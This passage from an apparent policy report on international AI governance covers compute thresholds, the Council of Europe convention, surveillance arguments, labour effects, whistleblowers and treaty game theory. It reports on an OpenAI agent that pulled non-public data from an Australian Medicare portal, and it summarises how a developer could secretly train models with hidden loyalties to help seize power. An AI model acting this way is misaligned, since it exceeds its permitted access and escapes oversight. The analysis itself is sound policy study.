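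The rule fails the test of necessity if its threshold is 10^20 operations of training compute. Training a model of that size costs about as much as a pair of shoes, and nobody has shown that such a model can be catastrophically dangerous. The law would also create a register of ordinary people who experiment with AI, which a later government could use for other purposes.

The case for a threshold seems to weaken between 10^23 and 10^22 operations. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23, so a government could at least point to a specific danger at that level. The best argument for 10^22 is that it would make evasion harder. A customer could split a job of 10^24 operations among 100 accounts and keep each one below 10^23, though training would be slower. Cloud companies can instead look for linked accounts and shared payment details, which affects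 far fewer people. If that stopped working, the case for a 10^22 threshold would become much stronger.

The right threshold will also fall as training methods improve. If they improve at the yearly rate the MIRI draft uses, then in a little over four years the security case for checking a customer who spends $17,000 would be as strong as today's case for checking one who spends $1.7 million, but many more people would have to identify themselves. A court that approved the rule at one threshold should not assume that it will still be proportionate after each reduction.

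Even at 10^24, a rule requiring cloud companies to record their customers' data and code would be much harder to justify than one requiring only their customers' names.

### Freedom of research and publication

Biologists restricted their own research before any government did. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, whose laboratory had helped develop the technique, and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until a conference could discuss the risks. They had no evidence that the experiments were either harmful or safe. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

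A 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments. Its advice became the basis for regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, treats the conference as a success with large gaps. About 150 molecular biologists attended, but only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Critics have asked whether the scientists were mainly trying to avoid tougher rules from outside.

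A voluntary pause raises few human-rights problems, because nobody forces a scientist to join. It works best in a small field whose members know one another and depend on the same funders. AI is a much larger field, and companies with billions of dollars at stake do a lot of the research.

Compulsory limits on publication have a mixed record. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012. Officials had found no workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, to obtain an export licence before publishing.

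Withholding a method intrudes less than banning the research, and a short delay intrudes less still. The Human Rights Committee also thinks national secrecy laws should not generally cover scientific progress. That weighs against the MIRI draft's ban on research into better training methods, which would cover work long before anyone could link it to a particular danger. MIRI would answer that limits on chips cannot last without the ban. This is a serious argument about necessity, but it supports restricting a few named methods more than restricting a whole field.

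Model weights are a harder case. A US appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Hardly anyone reads weights that way, but independent researchers do study them, and often cannot study a closed model properly. However, a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. If a model shows signs of dangerous abilities, a temporary hold on its release until outsiders have tested it, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend than a permanent ban on open models.

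Sundaram thinks the usual debate overlooks options other than leaving scientists alone or controlling them from above. She wants more attention to training, funding, professional norms and the institutions that shape research. These can prevent careless work while barely limiting anyone's freedom, but they protect much less against a person who has already rejected the norms.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

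Human rights are the main subject of the only international treaty made specifically to govern AI across many uses. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties would have to:

- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and protect elections, courts and public debate from it;
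- adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability;
- give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to contest its decisions, and somewhere to complain;
- assess and reduce the risks, with tests before first use "where appropriate";
- consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The last duty is only to assess the need, so a government that considered banning AI-powered mass surveillance and decided against it could still have complied. The preamble opposes arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, but preambles do not normally create duties.

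The Convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. One developer could face different duties in Norway and Ukraine under the same treaty.

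Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared successive drafts of the Convention and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly. She doesn't think the general wording weakens the duties, because they draw on existing human rights law. If so, the Convention's main contribution is probably its procedural rules on information, complaints and independent oversight.

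The Convention's exemptions remove those procedures. It does not cover national defence at all. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Critics have described the security clause as a blanket exemption, for instance in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). During the negotiations, ECNL (2023), a civil-society organisation, argued that national security can justify limits on rights only when they are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

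Under the final text, exempt security activities must still respect international human rights law, so a state that is party to the Covenant would have to justify its surveillance under the test above. But the person under surveillance could not use the Convention to demand an explanation or file a complaint. A secret search for illegal AI projects would almost certainly count as national security, so the Convention would offer the least help against the most intrusive enforcement of AI limits.

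The research exemption is narrower, as it does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's internal agent arguably interfered with those rights when it retrieved non-public data from the Australian Medicare portal. Australia has not signed the treaty, so whether the exemption would cover that case is a theoretical question.

The Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch register showed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

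At least four more signatories must ratify the Convention, including three members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. The Convention would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four had ratified the day after the October register, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

Once in force, the treaty would rely on national oversight bodies and regular reports to a conference of the parties. It has no court of its own and does not provide for fines, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. China did not take part in the drafting, so it could join only by invitation, with the agreement of every existing party.

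### The case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for intrusive prevention in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. As Sundaram recounts it, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful but survivable). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and he attributes this mainly to luck.

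It is lucky that nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and fairly easy to control. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have banned such common materials, and a few murderous people in each country would have been enough to destroy its cities.

He thinks three features of the present world would make a black ball fatal: governments cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, the world has no effective way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to cause mass destruction. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, a black ball will eventually appear and probably devastate civilisation unless the first two features change a great deal.

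Ordinary policing might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a million people have the means to cause one, and each has a one in five million chance of trying in any given year. That gives an average of 0.2 attempts a year, or two in a decade. If attempts are independent and all succeed, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − e^−2, or about 86%.

If police stop 90% of attempts, the chance of a successful attack falls to 18% a decade. If they stop 99%, it falls to 2% a decade, which is still 18% over a century. The threat of prison adds little, since some attackers expect to die and the attack may leave no courts to try those who survive. Police would therefore have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, but attackers look like everyone else until late in their preparations.

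Bostrom gives the extreme example of a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would wear around the neck. Software would look for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer. He presents it as a thought experiment about what a sufficiently dangerous technology might require, and accepts that its drawbacks may make it undesirable overall.

Bostrom's argument for watching individuals is valid on its assumptions, but nobody knows whether a technology as dangerous as he imagines can be invented. Better vaccines and air filters might let a society survive an engineered pathogen without watching its citizens. As long as dangerous projects need custom DNA or thousands of chips, governments may also be able to control these inputs by monitoring a few hundred suppliers and data centres instead of eight billion people. His case becomes strong only where dangerous projects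 no longer need such inputs.

### The danger from the watchers

The strongest objection to such surveillance is that it could create the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A system able to detect a lone terrorist working at home could also detect people planning a labor strike or an opposition party. Its builders may have good intentions, but they cannot choose who will control it in thirty years.

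Earlier tyrannies depended on the cooperation of many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still could not save the regime. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd defending the Russian parliament. AI could let a government read messages and operate weapons without relying on workers who might refuse orders.

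It could also make a tyranny last. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have tended to weaken when a leader died, or when people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no freer country to compare with. If AI systems also kept enforcing a ruler's instructions after he died, his death might change little. The objection is therefore especially serious for Bostrom's solution, which combines surveillance with stronger global government.

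*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer might secretly train a model to serve the developer's own leaders, and that loyalty could survive in every system others build with the model. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anyone else's.

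Some safety rules would add to this danger. Limiting frontier AI to a few licensed developers reduces the number of people a conspiracy would need, and a single world project, which MIRI mentions as one possible way to end its proposed halt, would reduce it further. Publishing weights spreads power more widely, but it also makes the model available to terrorists. Secrecy protects weights from thieves while hiding misuse from outsiders.

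Other rules reduce both risks. Independent evaluators who look for dangerous abilities can also look for hidden loyalties, though nobody has a reliable test for those yet. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems in government refuse illegal orders, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop its contract terms on domestic surveillance was a little like a soldier refusing an order, but it was a weak check because other companies could take Anthropic's place.

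Whether to accept a greater risk of tyranny to prevent catastrophe depends on how likely catastrophe is. If the chance were 86% a decade, many people would accept a considerable risk of tyranny to bring it down to 2%. If it were already 2%, surveillance that added a 3% chance of permanent tyranny would make the world more dangerous. Nobody can estimate either risk with much confidence. That uncertainty favours measures that a later government can reverse, and the monitoring of chips and DNA suppliers while they remain bottlenecks.

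### Checks that reveal less

Some inspection systems can confirm that someone has obeyed a rule while revealing little else. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons. A detector measured the material inside a closed container, and an "information barrier" reduced the result to a red or green light. This let inspectors confirm that the container held what the owner had declared without seeing secret details of a warhead. The governments never put the system into regular use.

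DNA screening can use mathematics for the same purpose. A supplier may want to check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without showing the order to the organisation that runs the list, and that organisation does not want to publish the list. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a non-profit foundation, meets both needs. Its method works roughly like the simplified example below, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

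1. The supplier's software turns a piece of the order into a number, say 3. It picks a random secret, 2, and sends 3^2 = 9.
2. The screening service raises 9 to the power of its own secret, 4. The remainder is 6, which it sends back.
3. The supplier removes its own secret by raising 6 to the sixth power. The remainder is 12, the same as for 3^4.
4. The service has already scrambled every dangerous sequence with its secret power. If 12 is on the scrambled list, the software flags the order.

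The service receives only the 9, which could have come from many different sequences because the supplier's secret was random. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can recover the secrets by trying every possibility. The supplier still knows the order because it has to make the DNA.

Developers could in principle prove in a similar way, without revealing their code or data, that a training run stayed within a limit, but the known methods are much too slow for the largest models. Simpler precautions can limit intrusion in the meantime. A cloud company that checks the identity of customers using its computing power could keep each customer's name and tell the regulator only that a customer had crossed the threshold. The regulator would need a court order to learn the name, and the company would delete it after a fixed period.

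These designs protect people from curious inspectors better than from a hostile government. Because the list of dangerous sequences is secret, officials could quietly add a harmless sequence to find out which laboratories were studying it, and the cryptography would hide the addition even from the suppliers. A court or an independent auditor therefore has to be able to read the list and see who changed it.

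## Protecting workers

Rules to protect workers from AI can aim to soften job losses, limit how software manages people, or protect employees who warn of danger. These aims need different rules, though people often discuss them together. Job losses and unfair software affect far more workers, but warnings matter most for preventing a catastrophe because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that it has broken a safety rule.

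### The evidence on jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The study uses records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

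Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. This gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% figure mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, not 19% of young workers losing their jobs. Dismissals and resignations did not rise. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth it rose about 4%.

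Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested explanations other than AI for the gap by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, holding various factors constant. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Held constant | Shortfall for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
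| Exposure to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates, which economists at Google blamed for the decline (Fortune, 2026), makes almost no difference. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after adjusting for all three factors, the remaining shortfall could be due to chance. But the education result is hard to interpret, because if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, graduates would suffer most even if AI were the whole cause.

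Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in entry-level employment than the table suggests. Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and new hires in four countries and found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Junior staff are harder to train at a distance. But the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do (the correlation was 0.7), so it is hard to separate the two effects.

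Findings from other countries are also mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen 28.3% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed (Bertheau, *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, 2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

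Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at American unemployment, focusing on June, July and August, when most graduates look for their first job. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

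These results can fit with Stanford's. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, but is missing from the programming figures. The ADP data suggest that such moves offset most but not all of the shortfall, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 2% while it grew in every older group.

The evidence so far indicates that employers have cut back on hiring young people for jobs that AI can partly do, and that AI is probably one of the reasons. It does not support claims of mass displacement, but the data end in mid-2026 and are a poor guide to how later models will affect jobs.

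Forecasts are less certain. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over a decade and warns that a recession could speed this up, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption': Goldman Sachs Forecasts Layoffs Will Displace Nine Percent* (2026). Many of those workers would find other jobs. The same article reports that employers attributed 120,136 planned job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, about 21% of all announced cuts. Employers may overstate AI's role, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

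### Notice, retraining, insurance and sharing the gains

A 1982 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, already requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the authorities in advance about dismissals for economic or technological reasons. Fewer than 40 states have ratified it, and the United States and China have not.

The convention would also not cover most of what Stanford found, because an employer that stops hiring has nobody to notify. Governments could require large companies to report how many entry-level staff they hire in each occupation. This would not save jobs, but it would provide official figures, so the debate would no longer depend on data from one payroll company's customers.

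**Unemployment insurance** tends to have the same gap, since people usually qualify by having worked. A 1988 ILO convention partly addresses this by requiring its parties to provide benefits to at least three of ten groups of jobseekers who would otherwise not qualify. The ten groups include people who have just finished their studies. Only a few countries have joined the convention.

Workers who lose jobs highly exposed to AI may need support for longer than other laid-off workers. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports the bank's finding that, since 2025, Americans who lost such jobs had searched for work for about a month longer than other laid-off workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

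**Retraining** is harder to design, because nobody knows which skills will keep their value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on book knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If that pattern lasts, governments should fund apprenticeships before more courses.

Governments can do all of this without a treaty. There is a stronger case for an international rule on sharing the gains, because companies can make profits in one country and report them in another. More than 130 countries backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals in 2021. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American. A fund for poorer states would face much the same obstacle.

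### How the ILO made a rule for platform work

Digital labour platforms, such as apps for taxis and food delivery, often let software assign tasks, set pay and block accounts. The World Bank estimates that up to 435 million people earn money through such platforms. In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work.

The ILO is unusual because employers and workers negotiate alongside governments. Each of its 187 member states can send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. Adopting a convention requires two thirds of the votes cast. Even a government that voted against a convention must normally put it before its legislature within a year or so, but it does not have to ratify it.

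The ILO's governing body put platform work on the agenda in 2023. Delegates agreed on the form of the new standard and its basic definitions in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*, and settled the rest in 2026. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated some of the most disputed articles in closed talks, including two on automated decisions, so governments had less chance to comment on them.

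The conference adopted the convention on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, while Britain and India abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). The United States could decline to join the convention but could not block it, as it could have under the consensus rule that governs talks on biological and autonomous weapons.

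De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains the articles on software. He helped the workers' side during the negotiations, so he may read the text generously, but he also prints it in full. States that ratify would have to make platforms do the following:

- Before people start work, tell them and their representatives if automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how this affects their conditions (Article 13).
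- On request, explain in writing any significant automated decision that harms a worker's arrangements or access to work (Article 15).
- On request, review automated decisions to withhold pay, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the relationship, with "appropriate human involvement" (also Article 15).

States must also ensure the responsible use of automated systems (Article 14), protect workers' data (Article 16) and prohibit deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds (Article 17). These protections extend to self-employed workers, although a state may adapt some of them to a worker's status.

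The important words in Article 15 are vague. De Stefano argues that a review must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the result, because software repeating its own calculation is not a review. That is the sensible reading, but the word "appropriate" allows a government to accept much less.

The convention covers automated systems that incorporate AI, according to ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, although it never mentions AI by name. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that it also covers people who label data and moderate content online. AI developers depend on these workers. But the convention applies only to platforms, so it does not protect a warehouse employee whose ordinary employer uses the same kind of software.

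The convention takes effect a year after two states have ratified it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. The ILO cannot fine a state that breaks it. A committee of the ILO's annual conference questions governments about their compliance and examined 23 individual cases in 2026, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). Once a state has put the convention into national law, workers may be able to sue a platform.

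### The stricter European version

The EU adopted its own directive on platform work in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If software suspended a courier's account because it had flagged her as a likely fraud, she could ask for an explanation and a review under the ILO convention. The directive would prohibit the software from suspending her account on its own.

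| | ILO Convention No. 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Software may decide, with a review on request | A human must decide |
| Written reasons | On request, without unreasonable delay | By the day the decision takes effect |
| Answer to a request for review | No fixed deadline | Within two weeks |
| Employment status | National law decides, guided mainly by the facts | If the facts suggest that the platform controls the worker, it must prove she is not an employee |
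| Workers' data | No use that conflicts with the convention's rights | Bans named uses, such as inferring emotions or predicting union activity |
| Who must comply | States that ratify | All EU member states |

The two-week deadline may help the courier more than anything else in the table, because she earns nothing while she waits. The ILO text is weaker partly because it had to suit countries with very different labour laws. Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that employers' representatives welcomed the text because it lets each country determine employment status by its own criteria. A rule with fixed deadlines and a presumption of employment would probably have lost many of those 406 votes.

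### Employees who warn of danger

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

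California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on another team, a contractor or someone who talks to a journalist would need to rely on other laws.

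The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. People may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. However, they must be reporting a breach of the law, so someone who reports a danger that the Act does not cover might not be protected.

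The declarations of 2026 add little to these laws. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels, but a dismissed employee cannot enforce a declaration in court. None of the White House Accord's four layers of control protects staff. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in 2025 would protect AI employees across the United States.

The Medicare break-in shows how these laws can fail to cover a case that matters to another country. If an OpenAI employee had written to the Australian government in August 2026, a month before the company did, California's AI law would probably not have protected her. The incident was far too small to count as catastrophic, and the law does not protect reports to foreign governments. Other California law protects employees who report suspected crimes to a government agency, but it is unclear whether an Australian agency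 would count. An international agreement could close this gap by requiring each party to protect people who report to any other party or to a common body.

Detecting secret violations depends heavily on workers who report them, as Scher concluded about hidden AI projects. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, if 200 people know, and 18% if 20 people know. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 98% with 200 people and 33% with 20.

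The calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality fear spreads among colleagues, so the true chances are probably lower.

Weapons treaties have relied on insiders to reveal secret programmes but have done little to protect them. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents while it was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia arrested him and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, but later dropped the case. The finished convention does not protect whistleblowers like him.

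National law does little to protect an employee who reports an illegal project run by her own government. A treaty could forbid parties to prosecute people who report violations to its inspectors, and other parties could offer those people asylum. A government determined to cheat would ignore the ban on prosecution, so asylum is probably more valuable.

Developers can fairly object that an employee may be mistaken, or may leak trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker. A designated office with security-cleared technical staff would reduce both risks, because the employee could show it the evidence without publishing anything. The law could then protect employees who make an honest mistake, but not those who lie.

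### Labour and safety in one agreement

Supporters of a combined agreement can argue that safety rules lack organised political support. Few people vote based on compute thresholds, but many care about their jobs, and unions have experience lobbying legislatures. If the agreement offered workers concrete benefits, unions might help get it ratified and object if a government neglected it.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada gives this argument some support. The three governments signed it in November 2018. Democrats in the House of Representatives then held up the vote for about a year, until negotiators strengthened enforcement of its labour terms. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, endorsed the revised text, and the House approved it by 385 votes to 41. Its predecessor, NAFTA, had passed by only 234 to 200 in 1993. Democrats also won changes on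 medicines and the environment, so the labour terms do not fully explain the larger majority.

That year of delay is also the best argument for the other side. The World Trade Organization had a worse experience at its 1999 meeting in Seattle, where President Bill Clinton suggested that countries might eventually face sanctions for violating labour standards. Many developing countries saw this as a way to keep out their exports. The talks collapsed, partly because of this dispute and partly because of disagreements over farming and how the meeting was run.

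An AI treaty that included general labour rights would meet similar resistance in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most. Neither has ratified the ILO's main conventions on the right to organise and to bargain collectively, and the American government voted against even the flexible text on platform work. Either government could use the labour provisions as a reason to reject limits on dangerous models.

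Labour terms also differ greatly in how well they work. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was violating the labour chapter of its trade agreement with the United States. In 2017 a panel rejected the American case, mostly because the United States had not shown that the violations affected trade. The newer US agreement with Mexico has a faster procedure that deals with individual workplaces and can remove their tariff benefits. In the first case, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao voted in an independent union within about nine months.

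The Mexican procedure is a better model for an AI agreement than a broad chapter on labour rights. A safety treaty could protect the employees of AI developers and let a small panel rule quickly when a company dismisses an employee who has given a safety warning. This clause belongs in the safety agreement because inspectors need the information that employees can provide, and it affects too few employers to set off a general dispute about labour law. Job losses and management by software affect much of the economy and can be handled by the ILO, where a single government's objection does not stop the work.

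## Why states join, comply or leave

A labour clause that wins votes for a treaty in one legislature may keep another government from joining. Negotiators therefore need to know what each state would gain by joining and what it could gain by cheating. Many governments are interested in AI. *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports, citing the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, that leaders of 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from nearly 50 a year earlier. But mentioning AI in a speech requires almost nothing of a government, while accepting a limit on training AI models could mean losing an industry.

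### A game with ten states

Economists study this problem with simple games. Suppose ten states face a shared disaster that they can prevent if their joint effort reaches a certain level. Each state gives up 1 for every unit of effort it makes, and each loses 20 if the total falls short.

If everyone knows that 100 units are enough to prevent the disaster, the ten states can agree to contribute 10 each. A state that backs out saves 10, but the total falls to 90, the disaster happens and the state loses 20, so it does better by keeping its promise. Doing nothing is also stable, because if the other nine contribute nothing, a single state would have to contribute 100 to avoid losing 20. A treaty can help just by making every state expect the others to contribute. It needs no penalties, because the threat of disaster is enough to deter states from backing out. Barrett, an economist who worked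 out the theory for climate treaties, describes this as nature enforcing the agreement.

Now suppose the requirement lies somewhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely. To be sure of avoiding disaster, the states need 150 units, or 15 each. Each state would still benefit, since 15 is less than 20. But one more unit now lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That unit costs the state contributing it 1 and saves that state only 0.2, so each state holds back, even though the unit would save the whole group 2.

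If nine states contribute 15 each, the tenth can contribute nothing and still have an 85% chance of safety. Its expected loss is 3, which is less than the 15 it would lose by contributing. If all ten reason this way, none contributes and each loses 20.

The outcome depends on the width of the range. In this game the dividing line is 20 units.

| Range of the requirement | What one more unit saves the state that pays 1 for it | Is full safety stable without penalties? |
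|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 2 | Yes |
| 90 to 110 | 1 | Only just |
| 75 to 125 | 0.4 | No |
| 50 to 150 | 0.2 | No |

### What happened when students played it

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a similar game for real money with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Players first announced non-binding pledges. Each could then buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and up to ten at €1 for a common pool, and every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents. A computer then drew the group's actual target, and if the group had missed it, each member lost €15.

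The average target was 150 chips in every version, and only the range changed. The theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips.

| Target | Result | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known in advance | 8 of 10 groups reached it | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 groups were completely safe, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
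| 140 to 160 | No group avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No group avoided the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Players facing wide ranges gave more than the zero that the theory predicted, but many gave only the cheap chips. Promises also lost their value, as the last column shows. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same pair, found that doubt about the *size* of the loss made little difference. Warning governments that a disaster might be worse may therefore have less effect than showing them where the danger begins.

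In related experiments, groups did especially badly when they did not know the odds, though early signals from members that they would pay a fair share helped. The participants were students risking small sums in a single round, whereas ministers deal with one another for years and can retaliate. With ten groups per version of the experiment, the success rates are also only rough. Still, the sharp drop between neighbouring versions is hard to dismiss, because it came almost exactly where the theory predicted.

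### How far an AI race resembles the game

The range for AI seems at least as wide as the widest in the table, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Better tests for dangerous abilities could narrow it, which gives rival governments a reason to fund the tests jointly before they agree on any limit.

The small number of leading AI powers makes cooperation easier than the ten-state game suggests. If the same total loss of 200 fell on two states instead of ten, each would lose 100. Even with a range from 50 to 150, a state that paid for one more unit would then save 1 and just break even.

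Restraint in AI also doesn't add up the way effort does in the game. A single state that builds a dangerous model can ruin the result for everyone, however careful the others are, and whether it broke the agreement or never joined. No state can therefore leave the restraint to others.

The biggest difference is that a state that breaks an AI agreement might gain a lasting lead over its rivals, whereas a cheat in the ten-state game only saves its contribution. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times the state's chance of winning. Cheating is therefore better than keeping the agreement only if the state is more than about 74% sure it will win.

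This is close to the result in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concludes that a state would need about three-to-one odds of winning to justify cheating. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, and an American official who sees a six-month lead over China might be that confident. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 50%, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win.

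*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case for cooperation, arguing that the race is closer to a **stag hunt** than a **prisoner's dilemma**. In a stag hunt, both states do best by holding back together, and each races only if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. States in a stag hunt can cooperate if they trust each other and have some way of detecting cheating. But the paper's conclusion depends on the payoffs it assumes, and a government that thinks the risk is small or the prize enormous will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about the danger could therefore change which game governments think they are playing.

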